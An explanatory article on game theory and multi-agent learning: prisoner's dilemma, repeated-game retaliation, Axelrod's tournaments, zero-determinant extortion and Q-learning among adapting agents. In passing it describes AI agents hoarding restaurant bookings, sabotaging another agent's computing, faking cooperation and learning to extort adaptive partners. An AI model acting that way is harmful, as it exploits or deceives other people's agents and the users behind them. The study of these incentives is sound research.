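# Incentive problems among AI agents that each pursue their own reward

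## How one agent's reward comes to depend on other agents

Incentive problems among AI agents arise when several agents share an environment and each pursues its own reward. An agent is a program that chooses actions to earn a reward or reach an assigned goal, such as a pricing program that competes with a rival's program or a language-model assistant that books restaurant tables for its user. An agent that does well alone can do badly or cause harm among other agents, because its reward depends partly on what they do and its actions change what they do. Game theorists worked out the basic concepts around 1950, and computer scientists applied them to machine learning in the 1990s. The subject has become practical as companies use language models as agents that trade and negotiate.

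### One agent in a fixed environment

Most work on learning agents starts from a model with a single agent. Sutton and Barto describe it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, called the reward, and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed, and the aim is to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time. Everything outside the agent is the environment, and a fixed table of probabilities specifies how likely each next state and reward is for each state and action.

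One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans or wait for somebody to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go home to recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of -3 if its battery runs flat, because somebody then has to rescue it. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery with a known probability. An engineer who knows these numbers can work out the best policy once and leave it running.

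Suppose the office buys a second robot. How many cans the first one finds now depends on how much the second one searches. If the second robot follows a fixed rule, the model still works, because the engineer can treat the robot as part of the office and add its location and battery charge to the state. But suppose the second robot finds the kitchen empty every Monday, because the first robot got there earlier, and adapts by changing its rounds. The same search in the same state then yields fewer cans this month than last month, partly because of what the first robot did. In principle the engineer could fix the model by also adding the second robot's memory and what it has learned so far to the state, but the first robot can seldom observe any of that.

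In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman called the one-agent picture "solipsistic" and proposed a replacement from game theory. In a Markov game, each agent has its own set of actions and its own reward function, and both the next state and each agent's reward depend on the actions of all the agents. The best policy therefore depends on the opponent. Littman had a program learn a small grid version of soccer by playing against an opponent that moved at random. It then won 99.4% of its games against that opponent, 26.1% against a simple hand-written player, and none against a program that had learned specifically to beat it. *Independent learning in stochastic games*, a later review by Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, calls the classical framework inappropriate for several agents for the same reason Littman gave. The framework assumes a stationary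 environment, one whose rules don't change, and leaves out the other agents' ability to adapt.

### A game in which both agents defect

The dependence between agents is easiest to see in a model without states or the passage of time. Such a model is a game as defined in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). It has a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a rule that assigns each player a number for every combination of actions. That number is the player's payoff, the reward an agent receives given what all the agents chose.

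Two agents each hold an item that is worth 1 to its holder and 2 to the other agent. They must choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice, whether to hand the item over or keep it, so there are four possible outcomes. An agent that hands its item over cooperates, losing 1 and giving the other agent 2. An agent that keeps its item defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the same game with two people who each prefer the colour of the other's cap. The game is usually called the prisoner's dilemma after a different story, in which a prosecutor tempts two robbers in separate cells to confess.

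| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoff to agent 1 | Payoff to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 3 |
| defects | cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| defects | defects | 1 | 1 |

Agents may also randomise. Let p1 and p2 be the probabilities with which agent 1 and agent 2 cooperate. Weighting the four outcomes by their probabilities gives agent 1 an average payoff of

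V1 = 1 − p1 + 2·p2

and agent 2 gets the mirror image, V2 = 1 − p2 + 2·p1. Agent 1 starts with an item worth 1, gives it away with probability p1, and receives something worth 2 with probability p2. The two choices enter the sum separately, with no term that multiplies them, so cooperating costs agent 1 the same amount whatever agent 2 does. That is a special feature of this family of games, which LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, study in the general form of a cost c and a larger benefit b. Over many rounds, they point out, payoffs depend only on how often each player cooperates, whatever the timing.

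A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. Since p1 appears in V1 only with a minus sign, agent 1's best response is p1 = 0 for every value of p2. An action is dominant if it earns an agent more than any alternative, whatever the others do, and defecting is dominant here for both agents. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see this, so knowing more about the other agent or predicting it better does not lessen the dilemma.

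A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one, provided the players may randomise, and observed that an equilibrium never includes a policy that is worse than some alternative in every case. In the item game, cooperating is always worse than defecting, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The definition holds the other agents' policies fixed, which is harmless when two agents play once without seeing each other's choice, but much less so when they play repeatedly.

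The dominance argument leads both agents to defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 2 by cooperating. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that admits a Pareto improvement. Even if only one agent defects, any change would take something from the agent that is getting 3. Nash included a game with this structure as the second of six short examples in his paper, but did not discuss its significance. In his game, each player gets −1 at the equilibrium and would get 1 if both switched.

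The waste comes from an externality, which is an effect of one agent's choice on another's payoff that the first agent's own reward leaves out. Agent 1's cooperation adds 2 to agent 2's payoff, but V1 does not include this gain. The two payoffs sum to 2 + p1 + p2, so every unit of cooperation raises the total by 1 and lowers the cooperator's own payoff by 1. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

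Language models behave much as the dominance argument predicts. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models released in 2024 and 2025 this game, with the same payoffs, and three other social dilemmas. When the models played once, five of the six almost always defected. The oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues had told each model to maximise its own points, so the results don't show how the models would treat each other under looser instructions.

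### Common, opposed and mixed interests

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) arrange games by how far the agents' interests agree. In a game of pure common interest, whatever raises one agent's payoff raises the others' too, as with two robots that share one score. In a game of pure conflict, one agent's gain always goes with the other's loss. The best-known examples are zero-sum games such as chess and two-player poker, where the payoffs always add up to the same total. Everything in between is a mixed-motive game. For example, two self-driving cars at a merge both want to avoid a crash, but each wants to go first.

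Zero-sum games have no social dilemmas, since no outcome allows a Pareto improvement. They are also far easier to handle. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can compute a policy that guarantees it a certain payoff against any opponent, however that opponent adapts. This may be why the field spent so long on them. Dafoe and colleagues used a rough method, sorting papers by keyword, and found that around 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to games of conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

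If two players have two actions each and only the ranking of outcomes matters, there are 144 distinct games, and Dafoe and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player nearly always removes pure conflict, because some pair can then gain by cooperating, if only against the third. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues sort failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and judge that virtually all real strategic interactions of interest are mixed-motive. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a platform for training agents in mixed-motive games, lists supply chains, joint ventures and open-source coalitions as examples, and treats the balance between cooperation and competition as a continuous quantity. The item game falls within that range, because each agent would like to keep its own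 item but would also be glad for both items to change hands.

### When the other agent responds

So far p2 has stayed where it was while agent 1 chose p1. Suppose instead that agent 2's cooperation depends on agent 1's. Then a change in p1 reaches V1 twice, once directly and once by way of agent 2:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of p2 on V1) × (response of p2 to p1)

In the notation of calculus,

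dV1/dp1 = ∂V1/∂p1 + (∂V1/∂p2) · (dp2/dp1)

The direct effect is −1, the price of cooperating. The effect of p2 on V1 is 2. Write r for the response, the amount by which agent 2's cooperation rises for each unit of agent 1's. The slope of agent 1's payoff is then

−1 + 2r

and cooperating pays as soon as r exceeds 1/2. A single-agent analysis keeps only the −1. An agent that works out its slope with p2 held constant will get −1 whatever r happens to be, and will defect even against a partner that would have repaid it in full. With a general cost c and benefit b the slope is −c + b·r, so the threshold is c/b: the cheaper the favour is compared with what it is worth, the weaker the response that will sustain it.

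In a game that two agents play once, without seeing each other's choice, r is zero and the argument for defecting holds. The simplest way to get a positive r is to repeat the game. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (LaPorte and Nowak, 2023) describes a class of reactive policies defined by the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated and the chance of cooperating after it defected. If agent 2 follows such a policy, r is the difference between these two chances. For example, if agent 2 cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 20% of the time after defection, r is 0.7. Over many rounds, an agent 1 that always cooperates then averages 1.8 a round, and one that always defects averages 1.4. If agent 2 instead cooperates 60% of the time after a defection, r falls to 0.3. Constant cooperation still earns 1.8 a round, but constant defection now earns 2.2.

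The second version of agent 2 cooperates more, but agent 1 gets more reward by defecting against it. Agent 1's incentive to cooperate depends on r, which measures how strongly agent 2's behaviour depends on agent 1's. A partner that always cooperated would have an r of zero.

The effect is weaker when the response arrives a round late, because there may be no next round. If the game continues with probability 0.8 after each round, as in the repeated games of Tewolde and colleagues, the slope becomes −1 + 1.6r and the threshold rises to 0.625. Adding players can also weaken the effect. In another of their dilemmas, each of three players can contribute 1 unit to a common pot that returns half a unit to every player, including the contributor. A contributor therefore loses half a unit net. If one of the other two players matches its contributions exactly and the third ignores them, the contributor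 only breaks even, so one perfectly responsive partner is no longer enough to make cooperation profitable. The response can also be negative. If an agent leaves fish in a shared lake, the others may catch them, and then its restraint reduces its reward by more than the direct effect alone would suggest.

It is disputed whether r is positive when two agents run on the same language model but cannot observe each other. Agent 1 might reason that agent 2 will probably choose as it does, so cooperating is associated with the better outcome. Hammond and colleagues describe this reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. If it is right, r is close to 1 and the agents should cooperate even in a game they play only once. The usual objection is that agent 1's choice does not affect agent 2's. The two choices have a common origin, and if agent 1 alone chose differently, p2 would not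 change. This objection is weaker for a developer deciding how to train the shared model, because retraining it changes both policies.

### Five routes of influence

Agents can affect one another in more ways than by answering one move with another. Five routes cover most of what researchers have studied.

- Payoffs: in an example from Hammond and colleagues, an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, and other people's assistants find nothing left to book.
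- Conditional responses: when one agent starts to overfish a shared lake, the others increase their own catch in reply.
- Learning: an agent that meets the same partner thousands of times rewards some of its moves and punishes others, and so shapes the policy the partner ends up with.
- Information: a self-driving car idling in a narrow car park signals that it is waiting for a space, one of the situations that Dafoe and colleagues describe, and the drivers behind it decide whether to wait or turn round.
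- Changes to what others can do or earn: one agent pays another to cooperate, or breaks into its system and cuts the computing power available to it.

The payoff route is the externality already described, and it works even if no other agent reacts. The other four routes are forms of strategic influence, the effect of one agent's policy on what another agent chooses, learns, believes or can do. They enter the formula in different places. A conditional response supplies an r within the interaction itself. Learning also supplies an r, but slowly, and the change lasts beyond the interaction, so an agent that has learned to give way will also give way to agents it has not met before.

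Agent 2 responds to what it believes about p1, so if agent 1 can pass off defection as cooperation, it gains the 2r without giving up the 1. A larger r means a stronger response to apparent cooperation, which increases the incentive to fake cooperation as well as the incentive to cooperate honestly.

Payments and sabotage change the game's payoffs. Suppose agent 2 signs a contract, a binding agreement that transfers payoff between agents depending on their actions, and promises agent 1 an amount t whenever agent 1 cooperates. Agent 1's slope becomes −1 + t even if r is zero. Agent 2 gains 2 from the cooperation and pays t for it, so any t between 1 and 2 leaves both better off than mutual defection does. Tewolde and colleagues trace the idea to the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 work on how private bargains could deal with externalities. The promise has to be binding because, once agent 1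 has handed over its item, agent 2 earns more by keeping the payment. An agent that can disable its partner's option to defect can take the 2 and keep its own item without needing a contract or a response.

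## Strategies that reward, punish and extort, 1950 to 2012

A contract changes another agent's incentives by transferring payoff. An agent that can't sign contracts can still change those incentives by making its own later moves depend on what the other agent does now. This possibility came up in the first experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran early in 1950. Both were mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American institute for military research. They had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play the game a hundred times in a row to see whether they would learn to reach what game theorists now call a Nash equilibrium. Alchian and Williams often cooperated instead. Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, suggested that people who face the same game repeatedly start near an equilibrium and then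 look for a better one.

The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story of the two prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Rasmusen's *Chapter Introductions for "Readings in Games and Information"* dates Tucker's notes to May 1950. The name "prisoner's dilemma" first appeared in print in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Flood and Dresher also showed a draft to Nash, and Flood printed ten sentences of his reply as a footnote. Nash pointed out that cooperation over a hundred rounds did not show that defecting in a single round is irrational. He also distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games that may always continue. In theory, players who know which round is last never cooperate. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both players defect there. Nothing they do in round 99 can then affect round 100, so they defect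 in round 99 too, and so on back to the start. Nash doubted that people could reason backwards through a hundred moves, and people play long games of fixed length much like open-ended ones until the last few rounds. The argument also requires each player to be certain that the other is rational. If there is a small chance that the other player always returns cooperation, a player can do better by cooperating until close to the end.

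### Threats, promises and commitment

Suppose agent 1 moves first in the item game and agent 2 sees the move before choosing. Agent 2 could promise to hand over its item if agent 1 does. Agent 1 has no reason to believe this, because once it has handed over its item, agent 2 will earn 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. So agent 1 defects, and both end up with 1. If agent 2 could give up the option of breaking its promise, agent 1 would cooperate and both would get 2.

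Much of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, is about threats and promises. A threat commits a player to a response that would hurt the other player, and a promise to one that would help. In both cases the player would rather not carry out the response when the time comes, so the other player needs some reason to believe it. Schelling argued repeatedly that players often become believable by giving up freedom of action. In one of his examples, a kidnapper would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim would gladly promise silence but has no way to bind himself. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to something he could be blackmailed for, so that the kidnapper could punish him for breaking the promise.

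A promise also lowers a player's payoff when it works, because the player then has to keep it, whereas a threat does so when it fails and the player has to carry it out. In the item game, keeping a successful promise lowers agent 2's payoff by 1. Its warning that it will defect if the other agent does has no such effect, because it would have defected anyway.

### How much patience retaliation needs

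Repetition can replace a binding promise, because an agent that breaks an agreement in one round can lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. The condition for this depends on four payoffs, usually written T (temptation) for defecting alone, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (sucker) for cooperating alone. In the item game they are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The condition also depends on δ, the probability that another round follows the current one. The math is almost the same if δ is instead a discount that makes later payoffs count for less.

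Nash's comments to Flood already contained the harshest conditional policy, now known as grim trigger. An agent that follows it cooperates until the other agent defects once, and then defects for ever. Against such a partner, steady cooperation earns

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

and defecting now, then living with the consequences, earns

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperation earns at least as much when

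δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is what a defector gains in the round when it defects. The denominator is that gain plus the loss in each later round, R − P. In the item game the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2, which corresponds to an interaction expected to last two rounds. If the temptation rose to 3.5, the threshold would be 0.6.

The threat behind grim trigger is credible. Once either agent has defected, both expect defection forever, and the best response to a partner that always defects is to defect. So if both agents follow grim trigger, neither gains by departing from it at any point in the game, including points that the game never reaches as long as both cooperate. Game theorists call a set of policies with this property a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In practice, the weakness of grim trigger is that a single mistaken move ends cooperation permanently, which leaves both agents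 worse off.

### Many equilibria

Permanent retaliation can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Game theorists knew a general result about this in the 1950s, but nobody had published it, so it became known as the folk theorem. According to the theorem, if a pattern of moves gives each agent a higher average payoff than it can guarantee itself alone (1 in the item game), and the agents are patient enough, then some equilibrium produces those average payoffs. In that equilibrium, each agent follows the pattern until another departs from it, then defects for ever.

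For example, suppose that agent 2 always cooperates, while agent 1 repeatedly cooperates for two rounds and defects in the third. Agent 1 averages 7/3 a round and agent 2 averages 4/3. Agent 2 still does better than the 1 a round it would get if it defected and the pattern broke down. This unequal pattern takes more patience to sustain than an equal one. Agent 2 is most tempted to defect in the round just before agent 1's scheduled defection, and this raises the patience threshold from 1/2 to about 0.83. Above that threshold, the unequal pattern, its mirror image and full cooperation are all equilibria. Constant defection by both agents is also an equilibrium, however long the game lasts.

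Patience therefore makes cooperation possible without making it the predicted result, and the agents may fail to coordinate on the same equilibrium. If agent 1 plays its part in the lopsided pattern while agent 2 expects full cooperation, agent 2 will treat the third-round defection as a betrayal. Both then defect for ever, even though each was following a policy that belongs to some cooperative equilibrium. The agents also prefer different equilibria, so even one that understands the game perfectly may hold out for the equilibrium that favours it.

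Schelling argued that people coordinate on whatever stands out. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York with no prior arrangement, many picked Grand Central Station at noon. An equal split may stand out in the same way. But what stands out depends on shared habits and culture, which two programs from different developers might not have. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) still lists equilibrium selection as one of two main difficulties for agents that learn separately.

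### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a tournament to find out which strategies do well against unknown partners, a question the folk theorem leaves open. He invited game theorists to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played hundreds of rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, and he ranked them by score.

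Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod sent the results to the entrants in a second tournament so they could design better programs, but tit-for-tat won again in a field of 63. He then recalculated the scores as if particular types of opponent had been five times as common, and tit-for-tat came first in all but one of these hypothetical tournaments.

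Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again, and it is easy to predict. The eight programs in the first tournament that were never the first to defect took the top eight places. In the earlier formula, tit-for-tat has a response r of 1, the largest possible, so a partner gets back all the cooperation it gives. In a long match, tit-for-tat never earns noticeably more than its opponent. It won because it and many different partners scored well together, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores.

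Tit-for-tat's success depended partly on Axelrod's set-up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when researchers reran his first tournament as small groups followed by a final, the programs originally ranked second and sixth did considerably better than tit-for-tat. In an anniversary contest in the mid-2000s that closely followed Axelrod's rules, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that performed well in every kind of tournament.

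A team from the University of Southampton won another anniversary tournament, in 2004, after submitting more than half of the 223 accepted programs. Its programs opened with a coded series of moves to recognise one another. Most then cooperated with a chosen teammate while it defected against them, and defected against all other programs. The chosen program's score depended mainly on how many helpers it had and how reliably they recognised it.

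Even in a two-player match between tit-for-tat players, one accidental defection sets off a long run of alternating retaliation. Over a long enough match, two tit-for-tat players that make any errors at all average the same payoff as two players that flip coins, which in the item game is 1.5 instead of 2. Tit-for-tat's retaliation is also not credible in the strict sense. If agent 1 defects once by accident and δ is 0.8, agent 2 can expect about 8.3 from retaliating and starting the alternating cycle, but 10 from continuing to cooperate.

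The usual fix is to forgive some defections. In 1985, Per Molander calculated how often a player can forgive without giving the other player a reason to defect, and for the item game the answer is half the time. If a partner always returns cooperation and also cooperates after half of Agent 1's defections, r is 1/2, so Agent 1's slope, −1 + 2r, is zero. Agent 1 then earns 2 a round however often it cooperates.

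### A fixed policy that ties two scores together

William Press, a computational scientist, found by accident that a player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma sometimes cannot change its own score. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, he describes how his program to search for stable policies crashed wherever this happened, because it assumed that each player's policy affects that player's own score. Press showed the crash points to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who sent back the general equations a day later. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, specialists in evolutionary game theory, commented in the same discussion that they had known of policies that fix an opponent's payoff, but not of the much larger family these belong to.

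In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) consider policies that depend only on the outcome of the previous round. Such a policy consists of four numbers, the probabilities of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. With the right four numbers, a player can force a fixed linear relation between its own long-run average payoff and the other player's, whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson called these zero-determinant strategies because their proof sets a certain determinant (a number computed from a square table of numbers) to zero.

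One use of them is extortion, a policy under which the other agent's best response gives the extorter the larger share of the gains. Suppose agent 2 wants its gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to be three times agent 1's gain, an extortion factor of 3. After every round, agent 2 subtracts three times agent 1's gain from its own and takes a tenth of the result. It adds this number to 1 if it has just cooperated, or to 0 if it has just defected, to get its probability of cooperating in the next round.

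| Last round (agent 2's move first) | Agent 2's gain | Agent 1's gain | Agent 2's gain − 3 × agent 1's | Change | Agent 2 now cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| CD | −1 | 2 | −7 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| DC | 2 | −1 | 5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a proof that needs no determinants. Add up the expected changes in agent 2's cooperation over many rounds. The total is just the difference between its probability of cooperating at the end and at the start, which can't be more than 1 in either direction. So the average change per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Since each change is a tenth of the number in the fourth column, the average of that column must also shrink towards zero. In the long run, therefore,

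V2 − 1 = 3·(V1 − 1)

The argument does not depend on agent 1's policy, so the gains stay in a ratio of 1 to 3 whether agent 1 defects, cooperates, alternates or moves at random.

The one-tenth scale is partly arbitrary. In the item game, with an extortion factor of 3, any scale up to 1/7 works, and a larger one would require a negative probability after CD. Press and Dyson also show that agent 1 cannot escape the extortion by changing its policy quickly or by remembering more than agent 2 does. For any long-memory policy agent 1 might use, there is a policy with a one-round memory that gives both players the same scores against agent 2. That equivalent policy can differ from one opponent to another, so a longer memory may still help an agent that meets many opponents. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* describes a policy with a two-round memory,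 found by machine learning, that did well against a wide range of other policies.

Agent 2 can use a similar method to set agent 1's payoff to any value between 1 and 2. It can't do the same for its own payoff, which always depends partly on agent 1.

### Why the other agent gives in

The fixed ratio alone does not make agent 1 cooperate. It could defect throughout, in which case agent 2 would also end up always defecting and both would earn 1. To see why a self-interested agent does something else, let p1 and p2 now be the fractions of rounds in which the two agents cooperate. The payoffs add up to 2 + p1 + p2, so the gains over 1 add up to p1 + p2, and agent 1 gets a quarter of that. Its gain is also −p1 + 2·p2, from the payoff formula. Setting the two equal gives

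p2 = (5/7)·p1

The extorter returns five-sevenths of the cooperation it receives. Its r is 5/7, which is above the threshold of 1/2, so agent 1's slope is −1 + 10/7 = 3/7. The two payoffs are

V1 = 1 + (3/7)·p1 and V2 = 1 + (9/7)·p1

Whatever policy agent 1 starts with, any change that makes it cooperate more often raises its reward. If it keeps adjusting its policy towards higher reward, it will therefore end up always cooperating. It then earns an average of 10/7 (about 1.43) per round, and the extorter earns 16/7 (about 2.29). Both cooperate in five rounds out of seven, and in the other two the extorter takes agent 1's item and keeps its own.

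Even a greedier extorter has to leave the other agent some reason to cooperate. With an extortion factor of 10, r falls to 4/7, and a full cooperator earns 8/7 while the extorter earns 17/7. As the factor grows without limit, r approaches 1/2 and the incentive to cooperate approaches zero. A factor of 1 with the largest permitted scale gives tit-for-tat, so tit-for-tat and extortion belong to the same family of strategies and differ in how much of the other agent's cooperation they return.

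Press and Dyson used Axelrod's payoffs to test a fixed extorter with a factor of 5 against simulated players that improved their own scores in small steps. In every run, the adapting player ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59, while the extorter scored 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens. With some other payoffs, if an agent starts by always defecting, its first step towards cooperation lowers its score.

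The victims in these runs are naive learners, agents that improve their own reward while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. An agent that understands what the extorter is doing can refuse. Press and Dyson compare its position to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or reject, and both get nothing if the offer is rejected. By defecting, agent 1 lowers its own reward by 3/7 a round and the extorter's by 9/7. If the extorter can still revise its policy, it may lower its demand. If it can't, because it has "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, agent 1 loses reward by refusing and gains nothing. This is Schelling's point about commitment again, since the extorter has an advantage because it has stopped adapting while agent 1 still adapts.

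The extorter also has to stick to its strategy when switching would earn it more. Once agent 1 has learned to cooperate every time, agent 2 could earn 3 a round instead of 16/7 by always defecting, though only until agent 1 noticed and stopped cooperating. The extorter is therefore not best responding to the partner it has trained, so extortion is not part of a Nash equilibrium. Extortion benefits an agent only if it keeps its strategy fixed while the other adapts. Weis and colleagues found that AI agents can learn to extort partners that adapt within a single game.

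If both players know about these policies, they can instead agree to fix each other's scores at 2. Neither can then gain by defecting, because neither controls its own score, and each can lower the other's if the agreement breaks down. Press describes this as an enforceable treaty.

### Extorters in a population

Two extorters do badly together. If each ensures that its own gain is three times the other's, both must gain nothing. This problem may never arise in a match between two particular players, but it is bound to arise in a population where successful policies spread by imitation or reproduction, because an extorter that does well will soon meet other extorters.

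Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which players copied others who earned more and new policies occasionally appeared at random. Extortion did well only in very small populations, where a player can succeed just by earning more than its immediate rival. With the payoffs used in the simulations, extorters lost this advantage once the population exceeded about ten. Larger populations mostly moved towards a policy called win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise.

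Extorters still helped other strategies replace constant defection. A population of constant defectors can last a long time because a lone cooperative player does badly in it. An extorter ends up defecting against the defectors around it and does no worse than they do, so extorters can increase by chance. Once they had replaced most of the defectors, win-stay, lose-shift could spread. Tit-for-tat can play the same role. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, also found that extortion does not last in large populations. They considered extorters that recognise and spare their own kind, much as the Southampton programs did, but expected the advantage to be short-lived because opponents would evolve to counter the recognition.

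*From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that natural selection replaces extorters with generous players who use the same kind of strategy. An extorter claims the larger share of any gain over mutual defection, while a generous player accepts the larger share of any loss compared with mutual cooperation. In the item game, both strategies have simple versions that depend only on the other agent's last move.

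| Agent 2's policy | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Payoffs if agent 1 always cooperates (agent 1, agent 2) | Payoffs if agent 1 always defects (agent 1, agent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Extortion, factor 3 | 5/7 | 0 | 1.43, 2.29 | 1, 1 |
| Generosity, factor 3 | 1 | 2/7 | 2, 2 | 1.57, 0.71 |
| Forgiving half of defections | 1 | 1/2 | 2, 2 | 2, 0.5 |

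The extorter and the generous player have the same r, 5/7, so they give agent 1 the same incentive to cooperate. Whatever agent 1 does, it earns 4/7 more per round against the generous player than against the extorter. Which policy does better in a population depends on how each does against copies of itself. Two generous players earn 2 each, and two extorters earn 1 each.

In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Akin (2012) described a class of policies he called "good". When both players use one, they cooperate fully and neither can gain by switching. Stewart and Plotkin showed that the zero-determinant policies in this class are exactly the generous ones, and that these make up a high proportion of the most successful policies in large evolving populations. Some successful policies are not zero-determinant, so the linear relation that zero-determinant policies enforce between the players'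 payoffs can't fully explain why policies succeed.

Stewart and Plotkin had also run a tournament like Axelrod's with nineteen strategies. A generous strategy got the highest total score and an extortionate one the second lowest. But the extortionate strategy won the second most individual matches, and the generous one won the fourth fewest. Extortion therefore works if the goal is to beat individual opponents, but it earns little when many of them refuse to give in.

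Experiments with people have given conflicting results. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma (2015)* describes an earlier laboratory test by Hilbe and others in which generosity earned more than extortion, because people cooperated with extorters only half as often as with generous players. These people may have been refusing to give in, as Press and Dyson expected of players who recognize extortion. The 2015 paper found the opposite, and suggests that the earlier subjects may not have had enough opportunity to learn that giving in would earn them more.

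Extortion lasts longer when the two sides come from separate populations, because extorters then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the microbes living inside them. When both evolved at a similar pace, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they gained at first because they adjusted quickly to their own host. In the long run, the slower-evolving hosts extorted them, taking more than 90% of the surplus on average in one set of runs.

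## Agents that learn while other agents learn, 1994 to 2020

The extorter in Press and Dyson's simulations kept its policy fixed while the other player adapted. When both players adapt, each learns about an opponent that keeps changing, partly in reaction to the learner. Computer scientists encountered this problem in the 1990s, when they began training several agents together with methods designed for a single agent.

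### Why the guarantee for a single agent lapses

The usual method was Q-learning, which dates from 1989. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate, Q(a), of what each action a is worth. When it takes the action and receives a reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r:

Q(a) ← (1 − α)·Q(a) + α·r

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally explores by trying another. If the environment has several states, the agent keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state, and includes the rewards it expects later.

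*A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) lists the conditions under which a single Q-learning agent is certain to find the best policy eventually. The agent must store its estimates in a table, keep trying every action in every state, and lower its learning rate, α, at a suitable pace. The environment must also follow fixed rules, as in Sutton and Barto's model. But when a second agent is learning too, the results of the first agent's actions change as the second agent's policy changes. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

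In the item game, defecting always earns agent 1 more than cooperating would at the same moment, but agent 1 can't try both at once. Cooperating is worth 2·p2 and defecting is worth 1 + 2·p2. Suppose agent 1 last tried cooperating when p2 was 0.9, and tried defecting only after p2 fell to 0.2. It then estimates 1.8 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, so it wrongly ranks cooperating higher. Lowering α averages out luck in a fixed environment, but here it makes the agent slower to discard outdated estimates.

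In 1994 Littman proposed minimax-Q, an algorithm that estimates the value of every pair of actions, its own and the opponent's, instead of what an action earns against the current opponent. It then picks the policy with the best worst case, randomising if necessary. In the soccer game, two minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against challengers trained specifically to beat them, somewhat short of the even score that a fully trained minimax policy would reach. Two Q-learners won no games in the same test, although one of them, trained against another Q-learner, had won 76.3% of its games against the hand-written player. Littman attributed their failure to Q-learning's search for policies without randomness, since every predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence.

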